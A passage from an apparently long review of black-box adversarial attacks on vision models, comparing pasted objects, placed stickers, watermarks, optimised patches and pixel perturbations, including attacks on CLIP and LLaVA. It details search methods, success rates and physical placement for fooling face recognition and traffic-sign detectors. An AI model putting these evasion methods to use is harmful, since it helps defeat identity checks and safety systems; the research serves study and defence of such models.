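The photographs differ in more than the object's position, so Chew and colleagues also put single objects of fixed size on textured backgrounds. The models again did worse on objects at the edge than on objects in the centre, and they did better on larger objects than on smaller ones. They process what is at the edge but lose much of that information when they combine the whole image into one embedding.

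Pasting at the border worked well in the 2022 competition but would probably work badly against CLIP, because the standard preprocessing for CLIP models cuts the image to a central square rather than cropping it around a face. A 4:3 photograph loses an eighth of its width on each side, and anything pasted there is removed before the image reaches the model.

The other objects in the picture also matter. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) describes a photograph of a cat and a dog that CLIP labelled "cat", although the model also responded to the dog. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), an image's embedding moves further from the label of any single object as the number of objects increases. With more than six to eight objects, the labels fit the image no better than they fit random noise. A pasted object may therefore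 be hard to pick out in a crowded scene, though the same applies to the objects already there.

Confusable pictures work on these models too. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched a large collection of web images for logos, graphics and pieces of text that would mislead CLIP, similar models and the multimodal model LLaVA. They pasted each candidate at random positions into images from other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the target. As few as ten images per class were enough to find the best candidates, and they then optimised where to paste them.

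Brown logos made the models more likely to answer "brown hair", and red and white designs made "Japan" more likely. Combinations of text and graphics reached success rates of nearly 100%, and the pictures kept up to 90% of their effect when used on other models. Unlike SNAFUE, this search needs only the model's answers, not its gradients. But the tasks were easier to attack than ImageNet, because a question about someone's hair colour or age has far fewer possible answers than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

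These pictures worked best at the top edge of the image, even though CLIP tends to overlook objects near the edge. This is possibly because logos and captions often appear there in web images, so the models have learned to take them into account. If so, the top edge may suit a logo but be a poor position for an object such as a toaster.

There is less evidence for multimodal models. Gairola and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision lost less accuracy than the CLIP models when an object appeared among objects it isn't usually seen with, at least in generated scenes. But it is a small model from 2024, and the strongest current models may behave differently. *ORIC* (2025) describes a harder test with 50 questions about whether an object is in a picture. Four multimodal models scored between 96 and 100 out of 100 on ordinary questions. When the researchers kept the same pictures but asked about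 objects that didn't fit what the scene suggested, the scores fell to around 60. The models tended to miss objects that were out of place and to report absent objects that would have suited the scene.

*RECAP* (2026) comes closer to a pasting attack, with a test that puts a small unrelated icon in a random corner of an image before the model answers a question about the image. The icon is meant to distract the model, not to produce a chosen answer. Getting a chosen answer may be harder when the model can reply in full sentences, because it can mention both the original object and the pasted one. The attacker would then depend on the question, or the system around the model, to force a choice between them.

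## Can an unrelated sticker or overlay work by placement alone?

A pasted picture can change a model's answer even if it shows neither the target nor anything that resembles it. A small, colourful sticker on someone's cheek can make a face recognition system mistake that person for someone else if it is in the right place. In published experiments, this often works when any wrong answer counts as a success, and less often when the attacker needs a particular one.

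### Everyday stickers on faces

Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, pasted ordinary stickers onto photographs of faces without altering the stickers' patterns. Their search could change only the sticker's position and angle. It used the confidence scores the model returned, but no gradients.

The sticker could go on the forehead, cheeks or chin, but it could not cover the eyes or mouth. Many face recognition systems include a liveness check, which looks for signs such as blinking to make sure the camera isn't filming a photograph. A sticker over one eye might make the wearer fail this check. The rule also makes the results more interesting, since covering the eyes would be an obvious way to confuse a face recognition system.

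The researchers attacked 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections, LFW and CelebA. LFW contains 5,749 people, and they used 8,192 people from CelebA. In a dodging attack, the search lowered the model's confidence in the true identity as far as possible, and any other name counted as a success. With thousands of names available, the attack only had to make the model confuse the person with whoever looked most similar.

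### Successful positions cluster

Before designing a search, Wei and colleagues placed one sticker at every allowed point of every photograph and sent the results to FaceNet. Some faces resisted the sticker everywhere. Among the faces that it could change, the successful positions formed clusters in 96.5% of cases for LFW and 97.8% for CelebA. Most of these faces had a single cluster, and the rest had several:

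| Successful positions | LFW | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Several clusters | 37.8% | 36.6% |
| No clustering | 3.5% | 2.2% |

Some clustering is inevitable because moving a sticker by one pixel barely changes the image, but so many faces had just one vulnerable region, which is more informative. In the examples Wei and colleagues plotted, the model's confidence in the wrong identity fell gradually as the sticker moved away from the best point, while its confidence in the true identity rose. A search can therefore improve a fairly good position by trying nearby points.

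The vulnerable region differed from face to face. Between 24% and 29% of successful stickers were between the eyebrows, 11–15% were on the chin, and the forehead and each cheek had roughly a fifth each. An attacker therefore can't rely on one spot for every face.

### A search that uses the clusters

Wei and colleagues built their search on differential evolution, a type of evolutionary search. For a dodging attack, it works like this:

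1. Try 120 random placements and rank them by how little confidence the model has in the true identity. Stop if the best one changes the answer.
2. Around each of the best placements, try the neighbouring points in eight directions and keep the most successful neighbour.
3. Create the remaining candidates by combining existing ones.
4. Compare each new candidate with an old one and keep the better of the two. Repeat for up to 30 generations.

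Step 3 is the ordinary part of differential evolution. If $X_{\text{best}}$ is the best placement so far and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two others chosen at random, the new candidate is

$$C = X_{\text{best}} + 0.5\,(X_1 - X_2)$$

For example, if the best angle so far is 20° and the other two are 70° and 40°, the new angle is 35°. This formula produces large jumps early on, when the candidates differ a lot, and smaller jumps as they become more alike. Step 2 adds a local search that uses the clusters.

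The method also changes its goal during a dodging attack. At first it only lowers the confidence in the true identity, $p_A$. Once the runner-up is within 10 percentage points of the true identity, the search adopts that runner-up as its rival, $R$, and from then on minimises

$$p_A - p_R + 20\left(1 - \frac{p_R}{p_A}\right)$$

where the confidences appear to be in percent. Suppose that one placement gives the true identity 40% and the rival 20%, while another gives them 45% and 42%. The original goal prefers the first placement, because 40 is less than 45. The new goal scores them 30 and 4.3, so it prefers the second, which is much closer to changing the answer. Lowering the true identity's confidence doesn't help much if the lost confidence spreads over thousands of other names.

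### How much the search helped

Wei and colleagues tested these additions separately in dodging attacks on FaceNet, using LFW photographs and the same sticker throughout. They also ran an exhaustive search, which tried every allowed position at 30 angles and stopped at the first success:

| Search | Faces misidentified | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differential evolution | 29.03% | 1,107 |
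| With the change of goal | 41.96% | 764 |
| With the local search | 54.81% | 871 |
| With both | 76.26% | 478 |
| Exhaustive search | 79.52% | 11,640 |

The full method found a working placement for about 96% of the faces that had one, using roughly a twenty-fourth as many queries as the exhaustive search. For about one face in five, the exhaustive search found no placement where this sticker worked, so a better search method could not have helped with those faces.

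The average of 478 queries counts only successful attacks. A failed attack runs through all 30 generations and takes at least 3,600 queries. With failures included, the average is more than 1,200 queries per face.

The table may also make plain differential evolution look worse than it is. The software stored each position as its index in a list of allowed points, instead of as two coordinates. Half the difference between two indices doesn't correspond to a consistent direction on the face, so step 3 may have moved the sticker to nearly arbitrary places. A random search would have been a useful comparison. If one placement in 1,000 worked, 3,600 random tries would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

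All of these searches take many more queries than pasting in the target's face, which took Bunzel and Graner about eight on average. Part of the difference is that the sticker search scores 120 placements before it first checks for success. But pasting in a face also succeeded for all 90 pairs at a harder task, making the model return a chosen identity.

The sticker's pattern mattered too, even though nobody had designed it to mislead a model. Against SphereFace, another face recognition network, one sticker succeeded on 43% of the LFW photographs and another on 64%. Wei and colleagues found that stickers with colourful patterns or some facial features worked better. A sticker with facial features isn't completely unrelated to the task, so placement probably wasn't the only cause of the higher rates.

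### Being taken for a particular person

Impersonation was harder. Wei and colleagues tested it on models that choose among fixed classes and on systems that look for the most similar face in a database. The second group included a commercial face recognition service. The ranges below cover three stickers and both photo collections:

| Model | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, fixed classes | 63–82% | 46–51% |
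| SphereFace, fixed classes | 43–73% | 30–42% |
| CosFace, fixed classes | 54–79% | 43–48% |
| FaceNet, database search | 43–80% | 42–59% |
| Commercial service, database search | 39–46% | 35–40% |

With fixed classes, the best impersonation rate was 51.11%. However, the target was always the model's second choice for the photograph out of thousands of names, so the attacker didn't really choose whom to impersonate. The rate for a randomly chosen target would presumably be much lower.

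Dodging attacks fooled the commercial service up to 46.17% of the time, with around 500 queries per success. Wei and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rates against the service partly to built-in defences such as image compression. The method therefore also worked on a system the researchers did not run themselves, but the result is weak evidence about services in 2026. Most research on physical attacks has the same weakness. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 papers and found that existing attacks focus on classic models.

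### From the photograph to a real face

Wei and colleagues also calculated placements on photographs of people, stuck the real stickers on their faces and filmed them turning their heads. They counted the video frames in which the model misidentified the person.

A flat sticker changes shape when it bends around a cheek, so the search had to predict how it would look to a camera. The software estimated a three-dimensional model of the face from the photograph and approximated its horizontal curve near the sticker by a parabola, $z = a(x-c)^2 + b$, where $z$ is depth. Bending doesn't stretch the sticker, so its length along the curve has to equal its original width $w$. The width $w_n$ that the camera sees therefore satisfies

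$$\int_0^{w_n} \sqrt{1 + 4a^2(x-c)^2}\,dx = w$$

For example, with $a = -0.01$, a sticker 88 pixels wide centred on the highest point of the curve looks only about 80 pixels wide from the front. A second step tilts the sticker to match the slope of the face from top to bottom.

Correcting for the face's curvature during the search made the attack much more successful. At best, FaceNet misidentified 98.46% of one person's frames with the correction, but only 59.78% for the same person without it. Across the nine people whose results Wei and colleagues published, the range was 93–98% with the correction and 48–60% without it. SphereFace and CosFace misidentified 82–91% of frames with the correction.

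These percentages are higher than the success rates on photographs because they measure how reliably a placement kept working as a person's head moved, not how many people could find a working placement in the first place. They also come from a small group of people.

Clusters also help here, because nobody can place a sticker on their own face with single-pixel accuracy. If the calculated point has other successful points around it, a small error often doesn't matter. The pattern also needs no special printing, so the attack avoids the colour errors that affect printed hats and glasses with optimised patterns.

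### Clothes and road signs

The same search also worked on systems that do tasks other than face recognition. One was a search engine for clothes, which returns shop photographs similar to the one a user submits. Before the attack, the top result showed the right item for 64.2% of the test pictures. With a sticker on the garment, this fell to 6.8%, and the search took an average of 343 queries. In one example, a picture of jeans with a sticker on them brought up jackets.

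Wei and colleagues also attacked YOLO, an object detector, which they had trained on street scenes with Chinese traffic signs. The attack lowered its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects, from 0.82 to 0.23. It took 435 queries on average and succeeded on 83.5% of the images according to the results table, or 85% according to the text. An attempt counted as a success if YOLO mislabeled the sign or didn't find it. In a small test with two real signs, YOLO read a speed limit of 100 as 40 or 30 from several angles.

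Even plain rectangles can change how a small model classifies a sign. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for one position where the same black or white sticker would make the model misclassify a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. They pasted the stickers into Google Street View pictures and tried every position within the area common to all three signs, at many sizes. The best black sticker changed all three answers to "pedestrian crossing", with confidences between 65% and 88%. This sticker was large, measuring 40% by 50% of the sign.

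White stickers worked less well. The best one left the yield sign's label unchanged, and judging by the averages, most other sizes probably fooled the model only on the merge sign. Many white stickers averaged about 32% over the three signs. Etim and Szefer evidently counted a failure as zero, so one error at 96% confidence and two failures would produce that average.

An earlier experiment used pictures of autumn leaves, which might seem to have landed on a sign by accident. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) tried three kinds of leaf on five signs, varying the position, the angle and the size, up to half of the sign's area. Ten of the 15 leaf-and-sign combinations produced a wrong label. All three leaves worked on the merge sign, with confidences around 97%, but only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign and none worked on the yield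 sign.

Both experiments used LISA-CNN, a network with only three convolutional layers and 16 sign classes. They used one picture per sign, so they show that such positions exist for this model but not how common they are.

### Watermarks that let the picture show through

A watermark is a good disguise for an overlay because viewers are used to seeing logos on photographs. In *Adv-watermark*, Jia, Wei and colleagues (2020) put university logos, conference logos and short texts on ImageNet photographs. They varied the watermark's position and its opacity, from 39% to 78%. They fixed its size for each run and counted any wrong label as a success.

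Their search combined a population of candidates with basin hopping. This method makes a random jump, moves to the best nearby solution and keeps the result if it is better than before. For the university logos, the success rate depended heavily on size:

| Share of the image that the logo occupied | Average success rate over five networks |
|---|---|
| 4/9 | 97% |
| 1/4 | 92% |
| 1/9 | 79% |
| 1/16 | 69% |

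The first figure isn't very surprising, because a logo that covers almost half of a photograph can hide most of what is in it. The last figure is more impressive, because a small, half-transparent logo changed the label in more than two-thirds of cases. Some of the new labels may have been closely related to the old ones, though.

Jia and colleagues also took 30 images and compared well-placed watermarks with the same watermarks in other positions. They measured how much each one changed the values inside VGG16, an ImageNet network, relative to the values for the clean image:

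$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_w) - f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x_w$ is the watermarked one and $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$. The change grew from layer to layer in both cases, but near the final layers it was larger for the well-placed watermarks, and only those changed the label. Since the logos were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that their position caused the different results.

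### Does the overlay only hide something?

The simplest explanation for all of these results is that the sticker or logo covers something the model needs to classify the image correctly. Covering alone can be enough if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and it probably explains much of the success of the large black rectangles. The model's confidence in the wrong answers generally rose as the rectangles grew.

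But several results don't fit this explanation. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues allowed watermarks only to the left and right of a person's face. The smallest logos, an eighth of the picture's width or height, hid no part of the face but still caused a wrong identity in 53–54% of cases. Wei and colleagues also note that most of their stickers on traffic signs did not cover the symbols.

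The watermarks beside the face would probably be less effective against a system that crops the picture around the face before recognising it, because the crop would remove part or all of the logo.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* shows how much a patch's success can depend on its exact position. Two of its 50-by-50-pixel patches fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% and 32% of images when placed at random. Choosing the best position for each image raised the rates to 84% and 94%. Placing the patch over the part of the picture that most clearly belonged to an object gave only 46% and 36%, so the best position is often not the one that hides the most of the object.

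Even at 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, both patches had at least one successful position on about 70% of images. These patches had optimised patterns, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement. But a pattern shrunk to a fifth of its width has lost most of its detail, and an ordinary patch of the same size might work nearly as well. Trying thousands of positions on each image also gives a weak patch many chances to change a label that the classifier only narrowly favoured.

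### When shape and colour can change too

Other attacks also search without gradients but change more than the placement. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) covered small CIFAR-10 images with overlapping transparent circles, triangles or rectangles. Each circle had seven settings: two for position, three for colour, and one each for radius and transparency. The program started with random shapes, changed a few settings at a time, and kept each new version that raised the classifier's confidence in the target class relative to the other classes.

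With 100 circles, the attack produced the chosen label in 94–99% of cases on three networks, using about 900 to 1,100 queries. With five circles, the success rate fell to 54–59%. The attack could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range, so the result looked more like faint noise than a collage.

That is a high success rate for a targeted attack, but the shapes did not succeed by placement alone. A hundred circles have 700 adjustable values and can form almost any coarse pattern of colour. A 32 by 32 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the search involved fewer values than one over individual pixels, but many more than one over a position and an angle.

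Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, searched over shape and position but not colour. Near-infrared (NIR) cameras film faces in light that people can't see, so recognition works in the dark. They used a transparent ink that absorbs this light, so it shows up as dark patches in the camera's picture but is hard for people to notice.

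The attack used four patches of ink, each defined by two coordinates for its centre and eight distances from the centre to its outline. Xie and colleagues also used differential evolution to adjust these 40 settings. As in the sticker study, the patches had to stay off the eyes and mouth.

Four face recognition networks misidentified people in an average of 82% of video frames when the people had deliberately placed ink on their faces. The average was 46% for ink in random places and 64% for printed glasses from an earlier attack. Results for random ink varied widely between networks. One network failed on 91% of frames, so the ink's position hardly mattered, while another failed on only 14%.

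The researchers also tested shape and position separately, this time on digital images:

| What the search optimised | Average dodging success over four networks |
|---|---|
| Shape and position | 83% |
| Shape only, at random positions | 17% |
| Position only, with simple shapes | 20% |

Position alone seems to achieve little, but the last row isn't quite a fair test. Xie and colleagues optimised the shapes and positions together, then replaced the shapes with circles, squares, rectangles or triangles. The positions had been chosen for the original shapes, so a new search with, for example, four circles might have found better positions and a higher success rate.

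Like the stickers, the attack depended on accurately predicting what the camera would see. When the researchers simulated the ink as pure black instead of modelling how skin reflects infrared light, the average success rate in the video tests fell by about 38 percentage points. They designed the attack for cameras that use a wavelength of 850 nanometres, and it may work less well at other wavelengths.

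Black-box attacks now commonly search for a patch's appearance and position together. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes earlier attacks that do this within a limited number of queries.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, used logos to attack CLIP-type models. They kept a logo's outline but searched over its position, size and colours, 20 settings in all. The goal was to get two models, one for ordinary photographs and one for infrared images, to give the same chosen label out of about 30. On the ordinary photographs, the attack produced the chosen label in 31–91% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with less than 1% for random patches.

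Random patches are a weak comparison because they presumably involved no search. The choice of logos is more informative. Zhang and colleagues used the Evernote logo, an elephant's head, to get the answer "elephant", and Ferrari's horse to get "horse". Although they could recolour the logos, they started with shapes that already suggested the target.

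## How does pasting compare with small changes to many pixels?

In the 2022 face recognition competition, contestants attacked the same black-box model with either pasting or perturbations, which change many pixels by small amounts. The two methods did about equally well. The contestants in first and third place pasted the target's face into the source image, while those in second and fourth place used perturbations. Pasting is easier to set up because the attacker needs no surrogate model, but a pasted face is usually easy to see, unlike a good perturbation.

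### Perturbations in the competition

Bunzel and Graner also tried a perturbation attack of their own, using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on a surrogate, moves every number in the image slightly towards what the surrogate would recognise as the target, and trims any change that exceeds the limit:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big)$$

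Here $L$ measures how far the surrogate is from recognising the target, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ brings every number back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

Bunzel and Graner limited the similarity score instead of the change to each pixel value, so the stealthiness came out almost exactly at the threshold of 0.5. Their surrogate was a single face recognition network, InceptionResNetV1. They cropped each face, scaled it to the surrogate's input size of 160 by 160 pixels, ran PGD on the crop and mapped the result back onto the full photograph.

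The attack failed. The competition's model gave the targets an average confidence of 0.0037 and never more than 0.22. If the average covers all 90 pairs, the confidences add up to about 0.33, and the highest one accounts for two-thirds of that.

Other contestants succeeded with perturbations, so this doesn't show that perturbations are weaker than pasting. Zhe Zhao's team also built on PGD, but computed the changes on several surrogates at once and added further steps to help the changes transfer. Jérôme Rony used a surrogate too. Bunzel and Graner had prepared their perturbation for one particular crop, whereas Rony allowed for different crops by sampling many patches of the image at every step and averaging over them.

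The organisers' figures for the top four are:

| Contestant | Method | Confidence missing from 90 | Average stealthiness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Meinke | Pasting, then pixel changes | 0.0001 | 0.60 | Most of all contestants |
| Zhe Zhao's team | Perturbation from several surrogates | 0.0005 | 0.54 | Second fewest |
| Bunzel and Graner | Pasting | 0.0017 | 0.64 | About 36,000 |
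| Jérôme Rony | Perturbation from a surrogate | 0.0155 | 0.68 | A few hundred |

Rony used a few hundred queries for 90 images, only a few per image, whereas Bunzel and Graner used 692 to get one successful image for each pair. A transfer attack can need so few queries because the searching happens on the attacker's own computer.

Rony's entry is also better evidence for perturbations than Zhao's. Adversa AI writes that Zhao's team started with adversarial examples, but also that Rony was the only participant who didn't try to combine two images. If the second statement is accurate, the images from Zhao's team also contained something from the targets' photographs.

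### Why one surrogate is often not enough

Later research suggests that Bunzel and Graner's PGD attack was likely to fail. Zhou, Yin and colleagues tested how the choice of surrogates affects impersonation (*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, 2025). Their perturbations could change each pixel value by up to about 4% of its range. An attack succeeded if the altered face matched the target's at a threshold where one in 1,000 pairs of different people would also match.

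They began with a single surrogate, a small network called MobileFace. They then trained a varied set of surrogates, some from existing weights and some from random ones, and kept copies from different points in training. In the last version, they also added small disturbances inside these networks that worked against the attack, so the perturbation had to succeed despite them.

| Surrogates | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Average over hardened networks |
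|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Varied set | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| Varied set with disturbances | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

The last column covers networks trained on attacked images. The organisers had also hardened the competition's model, so the 5.2% in that column is probably the closest comparison for Bunzel and Graner's attempt. Attacks made with the same single surrogate worked on 73% of images against IRSE50 but only 5% against IR152. An attacker who can't see inside the target can't easily tell in advance which case applies.

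Combining surrogates also helps with ordinary image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of transfer methods on ImageNet. The best pair combined random transformations of the image with an ensemble of surrogates and produced a wrong label 78.5% of the time on average.

### Pasting first, then changing the pixels

Meinke won by using both kinds of attack. After his pasted and blended images succeeded, he raised the classifier's confidence further with a method from *Square Attack*, a 2020 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues.

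Square Attack needs the model's scores but no gradients. In its standard form, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by the full limit $\epsilon$, choosing the direction at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether the whole square should be $\epsilon$ above or $\epsilon$ below the original values.
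3. Send the image to the model. Keep the new square if the score has improved, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with other squares, making them smaller as the search goes on.

An untargeted attack tries to lower the margin between the true class's score and its strongest competitor's. Meinke could see only the target's confidence, so he presumably kept the squares that raised it.

The square is about $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$ pixels wide, where $w$ is the width of the image and $p$ is the share of the image to change. In the paper's ImageNet tests, $p$ starts at 5% and is halved eight times over 10,000 queries, so in an image 224 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 50 pixels across to 3.

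Squares work well because convolutional networks process an image through small square windows. A solid block of changed pixels completely fills more of these windows than the same number of scattered pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the pixels in an attack on ResNet-50, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339. Replacing the striped starting pattern with a random one raised the average only to 91.

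Meinke had to find a suitable limit on the pixel changes, because a large one reduced stealthiness too much and a small one didn't improve the confidence. With a limit in between, he gained 0.0005%, which took him several hours. If that is a percentage of the maximum score of 90, it equals 0.00045 points. His lead over Zhao's team was 0.00042 points, so the pixel changes may have decided first place. They would hardly matter to an attacker outside a contest, because the model's confidence was already near its maximum.

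Diehl and colleagues had combined the methods in the same order in 2019, but they used pixel changes to make the paste disappear, whereas Meinke used them to make a pasted image more effective against the model. They started with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's label. It begins with an image that the model assigns to the target class, then takes random steps along the border of that class, keeping those that bring the image closer to the source without changing the label.

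The Boundary Attack usually starts from a complete picture of the target class. Starting instead from the source image with a target-class cut-out pasted onto it reduced the median number of queries by up to 81%. Diehl and colleagues expected this to help because the starting image is closer to the source and the attack only has to change the pasted region, since the rest already matches.

In one example with the target label "lion", the complete picture began at a distance of 152.7 from the source image, while the pasted one began at 29.5. The two searches then progressed like this:

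| Queries | Distance, starting from a complete picture | Distance, starting from a cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152.7 | 29.5 |
| 500 | 55.3 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 52.9 | 11.6 |
| 5,000 | 29.3 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 22.4 | 5.5 |

The search that started from the complete picture took more than 5,000 queries to get below the limit of 25.89, while the other search took at most 500.

Pictures of the target class also help newer attacks that use only the model's labels. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a photograph of the target class with the source image and records only whether each pixel value is higher or lower in the photograph. It then moves every value in the source image by the same amount in the recorded direction. On ImageNet, 10.1% of the directions from target-class photographs reached the target label at some strength and so gave the attack a starting point, about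 20 times the 0.5% for photographs of other classes.

### Why the query counts are hard to compare

Bunzel and Graner report that pasting took an average of 7.7 queries in the competition and 1.8 for an ImageNet classifier, far fewer than the thousands that many perturbation attacks need. But the number of queries also depends on how much the attacker may change, what answer counts as a success and what the model returns.

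Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, describe an attack that goes through the image one pixel at a time. It tries all eight ways of raising or lowering the pixel's three colours and keeps the best one if it helps. A surrogate determines the order, so the most promising pixels come first. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, tested Square Attack with a stricter limit than the original paper used. The following results are all for attacks that see the model's scores and accept any wrong label:

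| Attack | Model | Largest change to any number | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, 2020 | VGG-16 | 5% of the range | 100% | 31 on average, median 1 |
| Square Attack, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 5% | 100% | 73 on average, median 11 |
| Square Attack, 2026 test | ResNet-50 | 3.1% | 98.7% | 1,453 on average, median 366 |
| GreedyPixel, small CIFAR-10 images | WideResNet-28-10 | 1.6% | 100% | 1,997 on average |
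| GreedyPixel | ResNet-50 | 1.6% | 60% | 13,152 on average |
| GreedyPixel | ResNet-50 | No limit | 99.9% | 980 on average |

The median of 1 query for VGG-16 means that random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images before any search began. Pasting is therefore not the only kind of attack that can succeed with very few queries.

These numbers are sensitive to the test setup. Square Attack's average on ResNet-50 was 20 times higher in the 2026 test than in the other test. The stricter limit probably explains much of the difference, but the tests also used different images and query budgets, and perhaps different trained versions of the network.

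GreedyPixel's results also depend heavily on the size of the image and on the limit on how much each pixel can change. Trying every pixel once takes eight queries per pixel, or 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels and 401,408 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack could make at most 20,000 queries per image, enough to try about 5% of the pixels in the larger image, which helps explain why it failed on 40% of the ImageNet photographs. Without the limit on how much each pixel could change, fewer pixels had to change and the average fell to 980 queries.

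Pasting a face does not limit how much any single pixel value may change. In this respect, it resembles the last row of the table more than the other rows.

Bunzel and Graner, however, had a harder goal in the competition, because the model had to return a particular identity. Tariolle and Yger tested what happens when an attacker aims for a random wrong class instead of accepting any error. On ResNet-50, the success rate of one version of Square Attack fell from 81% to 53%, and the rate for another attack, SimBA, fell from 43% to 14%. When the target was a class that the untargeted attack would have reached anyway, Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time. Choosing a target is therefore a problem mainly when the model doesn't already tend towards that class. The competition had only ten classes, though, while ImageNet has 1,000.

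The number of queries needed also depends on what the model returns. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong attacks that use scores can succeed with dozens of queries, while those that use only labels need thousands. The competition's attackers received a score, so its figure of 7.7 queries should be compared with those for score-based attacks. A fair test would run pasting and perturbation attacks on the same model, with the same targets and feedback, and have people judge how visible the changes are. No such experiment seems to have been published.

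For a real attacker, the absolute number of queries may matter more than how the methods compare. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a paper on face impersonation, assumes a budget of tens to hundreds of queries, because commercial services limit how often a user can call them and charge for each call. The pasting attack's first success in the competition usually came within that budget, and Rony's whole entry also fitted within it. GreedyPixel's average query counts with a limit in place exceeded it.

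### What the attacker needs

Unlike pasting, a transfer attack can work without the target model's answers, but it needs a surrogate model that makes similar mistakes, which is hard to guarantee. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the transfer attack DeCoWA caused a wrong label for 94.9% of ImageNet photographs when the surrogate was the target model itself, but only 8.0% with a different surrogate. Two newer transfer attacks reached 16.1% and 19.5%.

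Using a surrogate together with queries usually works better than using either alone. Zheng and colleagues found that the strongest attacks in their benchmark used a surrogate to decide which changes to try, both when the attacker could see the model's scores and when the attacker could see only its labels. A pasting attacker could likewise test placements on a surrogate first, but this would save few queries because the attack uses fewer than ten.

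Both kinds of attack can aim at a chosen target, but they don't always need the same information about it. Pasting person B's face requires a photograph of B. The transfer attack by Zhou and colleagues does too, because it moves the embedding of the altered image towards the embedding of B's photograph. An attack guided by the model's scores doesn't need one. *Breaking High Confidence* assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the enrolled person's appearance and sees only how closely each submitted face matches, so this attacker couldn't use pasting.

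### What a viewer sees

After a successful small perturbation, the picture still shows only A, so the answer "B" is clearly wrong. After pasting, "B" may be correct, because the picture may also show B. Diehl and colleagues raised this objection to their own starting images, arguing that a picture that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial. They suggested testing models on several objects or several top answers instead.

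However, the competition's perturbations may not have been small. Wang and colleagues report an average structural similarity of 0.955 for AutoAttack, a standard white-box attack, when it could change each number in an ImageNet photograph by at most 1.6% of its range. The images from Zhao's team averaged 0.54. The two scores come from different photographs, and the organisers may have computed theirs differently, but the gap suggests that Zhao's team made much stronger changes. The threshold of 0.5 was as lenient for perturbations as for pasted faces.

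Similarity scores are also a poor way to compare the two kinds of attack. A small face pasted at the border can score about 0.98, higher than AutoAttack's 0.955, although most people would notice the face long before they noticed AutoAttack's noise.

### Surviving compression and blurring

A pasted face should survive image compression better than a faint perturbation. JPEG compression keeps coarse structure and discards fine detail, and a face remains recognisable even in a heavily compressed photograph. However, nobody seems to have published a test that compares how pasted and perturbed images hold up under compression.

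Some perturbations survive JPEG compression better than others. Zhou and colleagues compressed their altered faces at a range of qualities, and their attack with varied surrogates kept an advantage over three other attacks at every quality they tested. However, they tested only one pair of surrogate and target networks, and even the plain attack had worked well on that pair.

The 2025 contest on defending face recognition gives indirect evidence about blurring, which also removes fine detail. Bunzel and Graner's team won one of its tracks with a FaceNet model that blurred every image before recognition. Tremoço and colleagues report that two kinds of perturbation, computed on another network, succeeded at impersonation in only 6% and 20% of cases. When the goal was just to stop the model from recognising someone, the same two methods succeeded in 14% and 41% of cases, while a grid of black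 lines over the face succeeded in 71%.

The grid is coarse and visible, like a pasted object, and blurring can't remove it. But it hides parts of the face and doesn't show another person, so we can't infer much from the result about impersonation by pasting. The published results don't include a run of the same model without the blur, so it's hard to tell how much the blur contributed.

How close an image is to the edge of the target class also matters. The Boundary Attack stops at images that only just keep their label, so a slight disturbance may change the answer back. Diehl and colleagues suggest keeping some distance from the edge to make the images more robust to noise. With either method, an attacker who sees confidence scores can do this by continuing until the confidence is high. Bunzel and Graner's pasted faces and the images from Zhao's team both ended with an average confidence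 above 0.9999.

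## How does pasting compare with patches whose pattern is optimised?

Optimised patches and pasted pictures go into an image in the same way, but the attacker computes a patch's pixel pattern and lets its position vary, whereas pasting keeps the picture fixed and searches for a position. At random positions, an optimised patch fools a classifier far more often than an ordinary photograph of the target does, but it takes much more work to make, usually using a model's gradients.

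### Training a pattern for every position

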